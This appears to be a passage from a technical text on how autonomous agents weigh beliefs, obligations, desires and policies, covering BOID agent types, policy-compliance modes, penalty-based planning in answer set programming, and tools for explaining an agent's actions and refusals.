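The agent starts with the set of its observations and adds one conclusion at a time. It may apply a rule if the rule's condition is already in the set and the rule's conclusion is new and doesn't contradict the set. If several rules qualify, the agent applies the one with the highest priority. (The printed definition doesn't require the conclusion to be new, but without this condition the agent would apply the same rule forever.) The finished set is called an extension.

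In one example, the agent intends to go to a conference, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent has to keep the total cost down but would like a good hotel. The rules printed for this example don't produce the results that the paper reports, so the following version is based on its description in words:

```
B1: true → expensive_flight
B2: expensive_flight and within_budget → not good_hotel
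B3: expensive_flight and good_hotel → not within_budget
I1: true → conference
O1: conference → within_budget
D1: true → good_hotel
```

The letters show which component each rule belongs to. A social agent of type BIOD gives obligations priority over desires, and a selfish agent of type BIDO does the reverse:

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expensive flight (B1) | expensive flight (B1) |
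| 2 | conference (I1) | conference (I1) |
| 3 | within budget (O1) | good hotel (D1) |
| 4 | no good hotel (B2) | not within budget (B3) |
| 5 | the set blocks D1 | the set blocks O1 |

Both agents go to the conference, but the social one has the goal of staying within the budget and the selfish one has the goal of staying in a good hotel.

Step 4 is possible because the agent returns to its beliefs after each conclusion it draws from another component. If it went through the components only once, the social agent would reach D1 without having applied B2, and it would plan both to stay in a good hotel and to keep within the budget.

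The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that start with beliefs, because an agent that puts desires first is prone to wishful thinking.

| Order | Desire or obligation? | When an earlier intention conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | obligation | the intention prevails over both |
| BIDO | desire | the intention prevails over both |
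| BOID | obligation | it yields to obligations only |
| BDIO | desire | it yields to desires only |
| BODI | obligation | it yields to both |
| BDOI | desire | it yields to both |

A BIOD agent that intends to go to the cinema will go even if it is obliged to visit its mother, unless something makes it reconsider. A BOID agent in the same situation will visit its mother.

These agent types are crude because every rule in one component outranks every rule in another. A selfish agent, for example, puts even its weakest desire above its most serious obligation. The calculation only requires a priority for each rule, so a designer could instead rank a promise to a friend above a whim, and the whim above a dress code.

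Settling a conflict as soon as it appears can also be a mistake. Broersen and colleagues take an example from earlier research in which Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob and another to do a task for Chris, and he can't do both. He also has to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but people will consider Al unreliable if he fails to tell Bob. An agent that compares only the two tasks misses this consequence. The full version of BOID therefore computes several complete extensions before choosing one. Broersen and colleagues list ways to choose, including at random, but say all have drawbacks.

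In answer set programming, weak constraints can rank complete outcomes. With the expensive flight already booked, the hotel example becomes:

```
{ within_budget }.
{ good_hotel }.
:- within_budget, good_hotel.
:~ not within_budget. [1@2]
:~ not good_hotel.    [1@1]
```

The solver keeps within the budget because level 2 comes first. Swapping the two levels makes the agent selfish.

### Alice and her supervisor

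A ranking determines which motive an agent acts on, but a designer may also want to control how far the agent departs from the rules when it can't reach its goal otherwise. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) combine the theory of intentions from the example of Bob and the four rooms with policies written in AOPL. They point out that agents built on that theory could only ignore a policy or treat forbidden actions as impossible.

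In APIA, the controller changes the goal. Instead of `greeted_by(alice,bob)`, it selects:

```
policy_compliant(greeted_by(alice,bob))
```

This goal holds if Alice has greeted Bob and her actions have complied with the policy to the required degree. The rest of the theory can stay the same. A plan that would break the policy no longer reaches the goal, so Alice drops it, just as Bob dropped his plan when John moved to another room.

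The program keeps track of compliance with fluents:

```
a causes -auth_compliance(strong) if not permitted(a)
a causes -auth_compliance(weak)   if -permitted(a)
```

Alice loses strong compliance by doing anything that the policy does not explicitly permit, and weak compliance by doing something it forbids. No action restores either, so one lapse affects the rest of the plan. To tolerate a lapse, Alice has to perform a special action at the same time, such as `ignore_neg_permitted(a)` for a forbidden action `a`, which cancels the effect on compliance. The controller decides whether she may use these special actions and whether the solver should keep their number low. This gives six modes:

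| Mode | Actions the policy does not mention | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| paranoid | never | never |
| cautious | only if necessary | never |
| subordinate | freely | never |
| best effort | only if necessary | only if necessary |
| subordinate when possible | freely | only if necessary |
| utilitarian | freely | freely |

"Utilitarian" here means that the agent ignores the policy, not that it weighs consequences for everyone. Obligations have their own five modes. One of them, "permit omissions", lets an agent skip a required action if it cannot reach the goal otherwise, but never lets it do something it must refrain from.

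In Meyer and Inclezan's example, Alice walks through an office to greet Bob. The policy permits her to greet him if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. In a variant, Bob is her supervisor, and she must not greet him at all while he is busy. She does not find out that he is busy until she reaches the room next to his.

| Situation | Paranoid | Best effort | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
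| Bob is not busy | greets him | greets him | greets him |
| Bob is busy | knocks, then greets him | knocks, then greets him | greets him without knocking |
| Bob is busy and is her supervisor | waits | greets him | greets him |

In paranoid mode, Alice would wait until Bob, her supervisor, had finished his work. In best-effort mode, she interrupts him just to say hello, because an agent in this mode never gives up a goal to obey a rule, however unimportant the goal is. It prefers plans with fewer violations, but it counts a serious violation the same as a trivial one.

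APIA judges only future actions, so an agent that had to break a rule earlier can still look for a compliant plan from then on. Duties affect how Alice pursues a goal, but the controller has to select the goal. If a duty arises while she has no goal, she waits.

### Safe, normal and risky plans

Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, define three behaviour modes for choosing between whole plans:

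| Mode | Main aim | Tiebreaker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | a high percentage of explicitly permitted actions | a short plan | never |
| normal | a short plan | a high percentage of explicitly permitted actions | never |
| risky | a short plan | none | if they shorten the plan |

The percentage is a poor measure of caution. A plan with one permitted action and one that the policy does not mention scores 50%. If the agent first walks through a permitted door and back, three of its four actions are permitted and the plan scores 75%. An agent in safe mode would prefer the longer plan, although it is no safer.

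*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) lets a human controller change the agent's mode while it is carrying out a plan. The example is a mining robot that must collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a nine-square grid. The paper adds rules about danger to the modes. In safe mode the robot may enter only low-risk squares, in normal mode it may also enter medium-risk squares, and in risky mode it ignores both the danger and the required order.

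| Mode | Steps to collect all three ores |
|---|---|
| safe | 14 |
| normal | 12 |
| risky | 7 |
| safe, then normal from step 3, then risky from step 7 | 10 |

The robot makes a new plan whenever its mode changes. It judges its earlier actions by the mode that applied at the time, just as new laws usually don't apply to past conduct. It doesn't anticipate mode changes, so a cautious robot might do nothing if it could not collect every ore. Glaze and Inclezan therefore treat each ore as a subgoal and have the robot collect as many as its current mode allows.

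Their printed code for normal mode doesn't quite match its description. Among plans of equal length, it ranks actions the policy doesn't mention above actions the policy explicitly permits. The mining robot's behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake because its policy contains only obligations.

### A price for each breach

In risky mode, an agent treats all plans of the same length as equal, whatever rules they break. Tummala and Inclezan address this by adding penalties to AOPL. To the rule `r(L)`, which requires a car to stop for pedestrians, the designer adds:

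```
penalty(r(L), 3)
```

The program derives `add_penalty(R,P,I)` if the agent breaks rule R at step I and the penalty is P points. This covers doing a forbidden action, omitting a required one and doing something from which the agent must refrain. Weak constraints then add up the penalties and the time that the plan takes. Outside emergencies, they amount to:

```
:~ add_penalty(R,P,I). [P@2, R, I]
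:~ add_time(T,I).      [T@1, I]
```

In an emergency, the controller swaps the levels so that time comes first. Each entry identifies the rule and the step, so equal penalties for different breaches count separately.

The traffic example scores penalties on a scale from 1 to 3. The penalty is 2 points for driving past a stop sign and 3 for ignoring pedestrians, a red light or a "Do not enter" sign. On roads with a limit under 55 mph, the penalty for speeding is 1 point for going more than 5 but less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more over.

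Tummala and Inclezan describe three plans for a car that has to get from location 6 to location 1. All have four steps, so they are equal in risky mode. If we apply the penalties and assume that the car obeys the speed limit wherever the plan gives no speed, the scores are:

| Plan | Breaches | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1: drive via 5, 4 and 3 | does not stop for pedestrians; may run a red light | 3, or 6 if the light is red |
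| 2: drive via 8, 7 and 2 | enters a "Do not enter" street; drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 3: same route, at 45 mph on the last road | enters a "Do not enter" street | 3 |

The penalties rightly rank plan 3 above plan 2. But if the light is green, plans 1 and 3 tie, so the scores don't rank entering the wrong street above endangering pedestrians.

Adding up penalties can lead to a worse choice, because several minor breaches can outweigh a grave one. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a mode in which the car has to arrive by a deadline with the lowest possible penalty. If it can meet the deadline either by driving 8 mph too fast on four roads or by failing to stop for pedestrians once, it will fail to stop, because the penalty is 3 points for that grave breach and 4 for the four minor ones.

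To prevent this, Tummala and Inclezan propose a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for breaches that could harm people. They also add a constraint:

```
:- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

The constraint excludes such breaches completely, so the program would have no answer set in a trolley problem, where every option harms someone. For these cases, the controller can replace the constraint with a weak one at level 3, above both time and ordinary penalties. No number of minor breaches can then outweigh a grave one, mainly because of the level rather than the number 50.

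Tummala and Inclezan leave the choice of numbers to experts in the relevant field, such as traffic regulation, together with ethicists. Their own scale is only for illustration, and they plan to work with ethicists on a better one.

### What the penalties change

For a journey from location 6 to location 10, the two priorities lead to very different plans:

| Mode | Route | Points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
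| emergency | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10, through a "Do not enter" street and speeding on every road | 15 | 30 |
| non-emergency | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10, with a stop for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

In the emergency plan, the car drives at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. Slowing to 65 mph would not change its score, because all speeds above 55 mph take 5 time units and all speeds at least 20 mph over the limit carry a 3-point penalty. By the same figures, driving at 65 mph on all four roads would take only 20 time units and still incur 15 penalty points. The emergency plan is therefore not the best under the published rules, unless the program also restricts speeds in a way the paper does not mention.

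Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with that of Harders and Inclezan in two domains. In one, an agent moves through nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. Its policy tells it, for instance, to use a key before a badge and to keep out of burning rooms unless it has protective equipment. The other domain is the traffic example. The table gives the range of average running times in seconds:

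| Program | Rooms, 14 scenarios | Traffic with 6 speeds, 10 scenarios | Traffic with 11 speeds, 3 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour modes | 2.3–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 | 0.6–1.2 |
| penalties | 0.2–0.4 | 3.6–5.5 | 12.6–18.6 |
| penalties, improved version | not reported | 2.6–3.4 | 4.5–6.0 |

In the rooms, both programs found plans of the same length in every scenario, and the program with penalties was much faster. Tummala and Inclezan think this is because the older one has to compute percentages. In traffic, the new program was slower because it also optimises the speed on each road. The improved version saves time by checking whether the agent can physically perform an action before applying the rules about that action. For example, a car cannot stop somewhere it isn't, so the program can ignore the duty to stop there.

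The new program's extra time on the traffic scenarios produced better plans. In normal mode, the older program might drive at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because only the number of steps mattered. The new program kept close to the limit in non-emergency mode. In six of the 13 traffic scenarios, the older program's risky plan had fewer steps than the new program's emergency plan, because the new program stops for pedestrians and school buses even in an emergency.

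One of these scenarios also shows how much a plan's quality depends on the penalties. The car has to go from location 6 to location 4 while people are crossing at location 5. The older program drives to location 5 at 65 mph and continues without stopping. The new program stops for the pedestrians, but it approaches them at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Failing to stop carries the special penalty for harming people, while speeding towards a crossing counts as an ordinary breach.

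### Desires among the values

If all breaches are given penalties on a single scale, the designer has to compare every breach with every other. A ranking of values avoids this, but the agent's desires then need a place in the ranking. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* sets that place with the agent's degree of morality. For an agent with values on m levels, this is a number from 1 to m + 1, and the agent's desires occupy the level with that number. Values that were at or below that level move down by one.

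In the example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone standing in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its next is never to annoy anyone. It wants to reach its destination and to avoid delay.

| Degree of morality | Order of priorities | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
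|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safety, politeness, desires | asks | asks |
| 2 | safety, desires, politeness | sounds the horn | asks |
| 1 | desires, safety, politeness | sounds the horn | sounds the horn |

A hospital could use degree 3 for routine deliveries and degree 2 when a surgeon is waiting for the blood. It should not allow degree 1, because the robot would then put punctuality before safety. BOID ranks desires either before or after all obligations, so a selfish BOID robot could not give up politeness without also giving up safety.

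The framework uses temporal logic instead of answer set programming, so a value such as "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them" can apply to a whole plan. The framework compares two plans level by level. At the highest level where they differ, one plan is better if it satisfies all the values that the other does and at least one more. If each satisfies a value that the other breaks, neither is better. For instance, if "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" were on the same level and the robot could satisfy only one of them, the framework would rank neither option above the other.

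Comparing two given plans is fast, but checking whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Detecting a moral conflict, where no plan satisfies all the agent's values, is just as hard. The framework is also less suited to values that an agent can satisfy to a degree. It treats a one-minute delay and a one-hour delay the same unless the designer adds separate conditions for them.

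### Rescuers who change their minds

A conflict may also arise only after an agent has started its task. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study a rescue vehicle that has orders to save a particular person and then comes across others in need. They use hierarchical planning, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into smaller ones, rather than logic programming. But they also keep considerations separate, so they can test what each contributes.

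They compare five agents:

- The amoral agent carries out its assigned task and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up other victims if this increases its utility.
- The deontic agent carries out its assigned task but avoids hazard zones, such as areas with fire or flooding.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up other victims and avoids hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but picks up another victim only if it can still complete its assigned task.

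The utility of a state s is:

```
U(s) = 100·rescued(s) + 50·carrying(s) − 100·dead(s)
       − hazardExposure(s) − time(s)
```

The agent compares its current state with the state s′ it would be in after driving to another victim v and picking that person up. If the victim is five moves away and there are no hazards on the way, the agent gains 50 points for carrying another person and loses 5 for the time, so it makes the detour. For the dutiful agent, the full test is:

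```
Allowed(s,v) and CanStillSucceed(s,v) and U(s′) > U(s)
```

A detour passes this test if it is allowed, the agent can still do what it promised, and the detour brings about more of what the agent values. The utilitarian-deontic agent omits the second condition.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on 1,000 random maps. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones, and each victim had to be picked up within 45 time units. The vehicle could carry two people and considered detours only to victims within five cells. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other it took no extra time but still counted as a norm violation. The table shows how often the agents rescued the assigned victim:

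| Agent | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time | Norm violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| amoral | 72.6% | 100% | some |
| utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% | some |
| deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | none |
| utilitarian-deontic | low | 50.7% | none |
| dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | none |

When hazards caused delays, the dutiful agent also rescued the most people on average, and the utilitarian agent violated norms most often. When hazards caused no delay, the dutiful agent averaged 1.54 rescues and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.36.

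Avoiding hazards helped the deontic agent only when entering them would have slowed it down. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent always reached the assigned victim in time, because no trip across the grid takes more than 38 moves, but the deontic agent failed in almost a fifth of cases. The deontic agent never enters a hazard zone to save someone, although many people would expect a rescuer to accept some risk.

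The dutiful agent saved more people than the utilitarian-deontic one, even though its extra condition only rules out detours. This is probably because the utility calculation is short-sighted. It ends when the agent picks up the additional victim, so it leaves out the risk that the assigned victim will die soon afterwards. The dutiful agent's extra condition makes it look further ahead. The experiment therefore shows that checking prior commitments can correct a short-sighted calculation, but not that duty leads to better results than a utilitarian calculation that covers the whole mission.

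The comparison also supports BOID's distinction between stable and open-minded agents. The dutiful and utilitarian-deontic agents have the same norms and utility formula but behave very differently because only the dutiful agent protects its earlier commitment.

### Rules beside a learned policy

Designers can also combine moral rules with a learned policy, a way of choosing moves that a program has acquired by trial and error. In the vegan Pac-Man games, an answer set program checked the moves of an agent with such a policy. Another method lets the learned policy choose the moves until the agent violates a norm. An answer set program then computes an emergency plan for a limited number of steps, which avoids further violations or at least keeps the penalty for them low. The agent can then keep operating, but the solver has to find the plan quickly enough for the agent to use it. In both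 methods, explicit rules describe what the agent may do, while its wants remain implicit in the learned policy. A designer can therefore read and change the norms but can't look up why the agent preferred a particular permitted move.

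## Explaining an action or a refusal

The household robot left three actions undone for three separate reasons. In words, they are "I had no reason to" for the water, "I was not allowed to" for the pills and "I could not" for the safe. An owner who wants the action done has to respond differently to each:

| Refusal | What the program shows | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not" | `executable(A)` is missing | remove the obstacle or supply a tool |
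| "I had no reason to" | `desirable(A)` is missing | give a reason, for instance by asking for the action |
| "I was not allowed to" | the program derives `-permitted(A)` | ask for an exception, or change or contest the rule |

If the agent answered only "no", the user would not know why. She might repeat her request more firmly when a cupboard is in the way, or push the cupboard aside when a rule forbids the action.

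A designer can make the program derive the reasons:

```
refuse(A,no_reason) :- action(A), not desirable(A).
refuse(A,unable)    :- action(A), not executable(A).
refuse(A,forbidden) :- action(A), -permitted(A).
```

With the robot's original facts, these rules give one reason for each action. If the owner's husband also forbids the robot to open the safe, the program derives both `refuse(open_safe,unable)` and `refuse(open_safe,forbidden)`. The robot should then give both reasons, because if it mentioned only the cupboard, the owner would move the cupboard before learning of the prohibition.

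Each reason is enough on its own, so the robot should report both. It should probably start with the reason that is harder to remove, since the owner may then decide to leave the cupboard where it is.

Sometimes the robot needs a more careful answer. If the designer requires `permitted(A)`, the robot may refuse an action simply because no rule mentions it. The owner then has no rule to contest and should ask for a decision. An agent that cannot prove a precondition, such as the one that did not know whether the toilet was clogged, should answer "I don't know whether I can", so that someone can check.

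### Robots that refuse commands

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, observe that most robots able to reject a command have had only two excuses, lack of knowledge and lack of ability. They list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. Each corresponds roughly to one of the refusals above:

| Condition | Refusal if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it. | "I could not" |
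| The robot is physically able to do it. | "I could not" |
| The robot can do it now, given its other goals. | "I could not", at least for the moment |
| The robot's social role obliges it to do it. | "I had no reason to" |
| Doing it violates no normative principle. | "I was not allowed to" |

Their robot adopts a goal by this rule:

```
obl(α,φ) ∧ ¬per(α,¬φ)  ⇒  goal(α,φ)
```

A robotic agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave φ undone. A supervisor's wish creates this obligation, unless only an administrator may set the goal. The agent is permitted to leave φ undone if there is a risk of harm to anyone, including itself.

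In the main demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface, and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has no belief about the edge, so it adopts the goal. Its walking routine switches on the sonar, finds nothing to stand on and reports a failure. The robot answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the command, the robot already believes there is no support ahead, so the rule about harm applies and it answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promises to catch it, which creates an exception to the rule, and the robot walks when told again.

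The robot faced the same danger both times, but it explained its first refusal as an inability and its second as a matter of safety. The explanations differed because the walking routine detected the danger the first time and the permission rules detected it the second. "Cannot" was misleading, since the robot could have walked off the edge. A person who took it literally might look for a broken motor instead of offering to catch the robot, which makes sense only if the problem is safety. A designer can avoid this by moving safety checks from the routines for individual actions into the permission rules.

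The robot checks first whether it knows how to do the action, then whether to adopt the goal, then whether the attempt failed. It reports only the first problem it finds, so a person who solves that problem may run into another. Briggs and Scheutz also hand-coded, case by case, the functions that choose the wording.

In other demonstrations, the robot refused either because of an obstacle or because the speaker lacked authority over it. These demonstrations show that one architecture can produce several kinds of refusal, but Briggs and Scheutz had not yet tested with participants whether the refusals help anyone. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later discussed when a robot should reject a harmful command and how it should phrase the rejection.

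### Tracing a conclusion to its rules

The `refuse` rules give the kind of reason, but the listener may also want to know which cupboard or which rule. Answering this requires a tool that can trace a conclusion through the program. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys such tools for answer set programming and sorts them by the question a user might ask, such as why an atom is or isn't in an answer set, or why the solver ranks an answer set as the best.

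It is easiest to explain an atom that is present. The tool finds a rule that has the atom as its head and whose body holds, then does the same for each condition in the body until it reaches facts. An atom may have more than one such rule. Suppose the robot can act on a wish or on a duty:

```
do(A) :- desirable(A), executable(A), not -permitted(A).
do(A) :- obl(A), executable(A).
```

If the owner has asked for water and the robot also has a duty to bring it to a thirsty patient, both rules produce `do(fetch_water)`.

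*Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) defines explanations formally. To build a support graph, we choose, for each atom in the answer set, one rule that concludes it and whose conditions all hold. We then draw an arrow to the atom from each condition that the rule requires to be true. The graph is an explanation if it has no cycles. A second answer set program can compute these explanations, one per answer set. The robot's trip to the kitchen has two explanations, one through the wish and one through the duty. Both are correct, but an owner who hears only "because you asked" might cancel her request and expect the robot to stop, even though it would still have a duty to go.

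*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) introduced xclingo, a tool that builds trees of this sort in plain language. The designer writes a sentence for each rule in a comment line, so an ordinary solver can still run the program. She can also choose which atoms to explain and which rules to leave out.

Xclingo omits conditions with default negation from its explanations. Eiter and colleagues show this with a program in which an owner sells a donkey if it is old and not a musician. Xclingo's explanation of the sale includes that the donkey is old but not that it isn't a musician. An explanation of why the robot brought the water would include the wish and the ability but not the lack of a prohibition. This is normal in conversation, since people rarely add that nothing forbade them to pour a glass of water. But an inspector who wants to know whether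 the robot checked its permissions needs the missing condition.

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system s(CASP) justifies its answers. The system starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. The path it takes becomes the justification, which it can also print in English. In the donkey program, a donkey is a musician unless its owner sells it, and the owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician. The system therefore explains the sale by the lack of evidence that the donkey is a musician, and explains this lack by assuming the sale.

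This circularity comes from the program, which has two answer sets, one with a sale and one with a musician, like the earlier program with `a` and `b`. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) treats guessed atoms in such cases as assumptions that need no further explanation. An agent could truthfully answer that it had two acceptable options and picked one.

### Why something was not derived

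We can explain why an atom is present by citing one rule that derives it, but to explain why it is absent, we have to show that every rule for it fails. In the example above, the robot did not open the safe because the safe is blocked, which makes both rules for `do` fail. If the program had ten rules for `do`, we would have to show that all ten fail.

Each branch of such an explanation can end at a fact that blocks a rule, such as `blocked(open_safe)`, or at an atom that no rule or fact supplies, such as `desirable(fetch_water)`. A branch can also run in a circle, in which case the explanation must show that the conclusions support only each other.

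Xclingo explains only atoms in the answer set, so it cannot explain why `do(fetch_pills)` is missing. The `refuse` rules help by adding an atom for each refusal, and xclingo can trace `refuse(fetch_pills,forbidden)` to the prohibition. But `refuse(fetch_water,no_reason)` depends on the absence of a wish, so its explanation tree would contain only the fact that fetching water is an action.

Another approach is to find changes to the program that would make an atom true or false. Why-not provenance, one of the methods that *Explainable Answer-set Programming* (2023) describes, does this without a particular answer set.

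People who ask why something happened often have a specific alternative in mind. "Why did you take the bus?" may mean "rather than walk" or "rather than wait for me", and the two questions need different answers. A contrastive explanation addresses that alternative. In a method Eiter and colleagues describe, the system looks for the smallest change to the original program that would make the alternative true. It may remove rules and add facts from a list the designer has approved. The explanation consists of the rules that produced the actual result, the rules that would have produced the alternative, and the changes.

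For the household robot, the changes are the remedies already mentioned, so we can tell the kind of refusal from the kind of change. But if the designer's list contains no wishes, the method cannot find the change for the water example.

Constraints need separate treatment because they produce no atoms. In the suitcase program, the agent got key 2 first, and the rule responsible is the choice rule, which lets the solver pick any action. A tree that ended there would not answer the question. Instead, we can forbid the step and solve again:

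```
:- occurs(get_key(2),0).
```

The program now has no answer set, because every two-step plan that unlocks the suitcase starts with getting this key. A debugging tool can look for a minimal set of rules that cannot all be true at once. Here that set would include the goal, the precondition for opening the latch and the rule that a latch stays down unless something changes it. In words, the agent got the key because otherwise it could not have unlocked the suitcase in time. This explanation covers both what the agent wanted and what it could do.

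Eiter and colleagues point out that most user questions can be rephrased as asking why a program has no answer set. For instance, to explain why a solution is the best, one adds a constraint that requires a lower penalty and asks why no solution satisfies it. They found no method designed specifically for this question, and of the eight tools they compare, only a debugger supports weak constraints. This is a serious gap for agents that use weak constraints to weigh pain against a filled tooth, or speeding against a deadline.

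Explanations can also become too long to be useful. Eiter and colleagues cite a recent finding that grouping details helped people understand explanations, and leaving out details reduced the effort of reading them.

### Forbid the choice and solve again

Merhout and Inclezan built a system that explains choices made with weak constraints. Its hospital scheduler follows twenty policies. One forbids understaffing a shift, another requires consecutive days off for nurses, and the other 18 concern the preferences of individual nurses. The penalty for violating a policy is 3 points, except for understaffing, where it is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. A night shift with one nurse instead of three therefore has a penalty of 7 points.

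The system computes a roster, turns the user's question into a constraint that rules out the original choice, and solves the program again. It then reports the penalties in the new roster as reasons for the original choice.

One of Merhout and Inclezan's examples is a question about why Zelda had 3 February 2024 off. The system adds this constraint, in which 34 is the day of the year:

```
:- assigned(zelda,34,weekly_day_off).
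```

The new roster has a penalty of 3 because it violates the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off must be a Saturday. The system looks up a sentence attached to this policy and explains that without the day off, every possible schedule would violate at least one policy.

The other question is why Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February:

```
:- not assigned(howard,39,day).
```

No policy concerns Howard's preferences, so the solver has to search through the preferences of all the other nurses for a way to fit him in. The search did not finish, so Merhout and Inclezan set a limit of five seconds, after which the system uses the latest roster found. In that roster, Yanni works the night shift although she prefers days. The explanation is that if Howard had the day shift, all possible schedules would violate policies, such as the one about Yanni. It includes a note that other schedules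 might violate different policies.

The first explanation may well be right, but the solver's result does not fully support the second. Because the search stopped early, there could be a schedule in which Howard works the day shift and nobody's preferences suffer, a possibility the note does not mention. If such a schedule exists, the correct explanation for Howard is that several rosters were equally good and the solver happened to pick one without him on that shift.

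A designer can ask about this directly. Let `n` be the total penalty of the original roster:

```
:- not assigned(howard,39,day).
:- #sum { P,R : add_penalty(R,P) } > n.
```

The lower constraint adds up the penalties and discards every roster that is worse than the original. If an answer set remains, Howard could have been given the shift without making the roster worse. The solver can stop at the first answer set it finds, without proving that it is the best, but showing that none exists could still take a long time.

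With this addition, solving again can separate several kinds of answer:

| Result when the solver must make the other choice | What the system can tell the user |
|---|---|
| no answer set | The other choice was impossible. |
| only rosters with a higher penalty | The other choice would have broken a policy. |
| a roster with the same penalty | Nothing counted against the other choice. |

The top row depends on which rules the designer wrote as constraints. Merhout and Inclezan's scheduler has constraints against giving a nurse two shifts on the same day or fewer than 20 working days. A nurse could easily work only 19 days, so calling this impossible would present a staffing rule as an inability.

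The middle row has a similar problem. The program represents Zelda's wish for free Saturdays as a policy, with an attached sentence stating that the agent "must" schedule her day off on a Saturday. Howard is likewise told that the agent must give Yanni her preferred shift. He may believe that a rule keeps him off the day shift and complain to the hospital, when he could ask Yanni to swap if he knew that she likes working days.

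In the scheduler's defence, a hospital could give it a real duty to respect nurses' wishes. Yanni has the wish, and the scheduler has the duty to take it into account. But the explanation leaves out the wish, which is the part that Howard can do something about, and "must" is too strong for a rule that the scheduler may break for 3 points. A designer could record where each policy comes from:

```
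origin(ps4, wish(yanni)).
origin(sr1, hospital).
```

Here `ps4` is the policy about Yanni's shifts and `sr1` is the one about understaffing. The system could then report that Yanni had asked for day shifts. Tummala and Inclezan argue that labeled policies allow better explanations than plain weak constraints. The labels are also a convenient place to record where a rule came from.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people:

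| Response | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| It made sense. | 75% | 75% |
| It made sense after rereading. | 16.7% | 25% |
| It did not make sense. | 8.3% | 0% |
| It gave too little information. | 25% | 41.7% |
| It gave the right amount. | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| It gave too much. | 8.3% | 0% |

Nine of the 12 participants understood each explanation at once, and five wanted more information about Howard. One of the five wrote that the explanation should give all the reasons instead of the note. With so few participants, the difference between the two examples could easily be due to chance. The survey did not compare these explanations with others or test whether participants knew what to do next. Participants also could not have noticed that the search had stopped early, so their answers show that the text was readable but not whether it was true.

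### How people explain what they do

The psychologist Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, distinguishes an agent's reasons for an intentional action from enabling factors, such as skill or opportunity. If a woman climbs a wall, "she wanted to see over it" gives a reason, and "she has strong fingers" gives an enabling factor, which explains how she managed it. This distinction closely matches the one between desirable and executable actions.

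An older theory in psychology sorts explanations by whether they refer to the person or to the situation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, used six studies to compare its predictions with those of Malle's theory. *Conceptual Structure and Social Functions of Behavior Explanations* analyses explanations that people gave in their own words and argues that people make finer distinctions than the older theory allows.

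Users are unlikely to ask for an explanation when an agent behaves as expected, so the most relevant evidence concerns surprising behaviour. In the four studies of *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, participants explained puzzling actions in their own words. They overwhelmingly referred to what the person wanted or thought rather than to character traits. This supports using an agent's goals and beliefs to explain its behaviour to users, although the studies were about people, not robots.

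An explanation can also describe the history of a reason, meaning what led to it. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie's reason for punishing her son is that he broke a window. Someone else might explain the punishment by calling her a tyrant, but Jessie would never think, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Her character helps explain why she had that reason. Similarly, the household robot's reason for leaving the pills alone is the prohibition, which might have been added because a visiting child once swallowed some. The owner needs to know this history to decide whether the rule still makes sense, but no tool can trace it in the program unless somebody recorded it.

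Malle divides reasons into beliefs, desires and "valuings", which express a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use these concepts to explain the behaviour of BDI agents. Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who can get coffee in three places. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and he needs a staff card to get it. Ann's office has good coffee, which he can get only if she is there. The shop sells very good coffee.

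If Jo goes to the shop, the system explains his choice by giving the condition that made the shop possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and his preference among the options that remained. When Ann is out and a staff card is available, the explanation is that he had money, that Ann's absence ruled out her office, and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The system can also mention Jo's goal and "links", which are steps he took to make a later step possible, such as paying to get the coffee.

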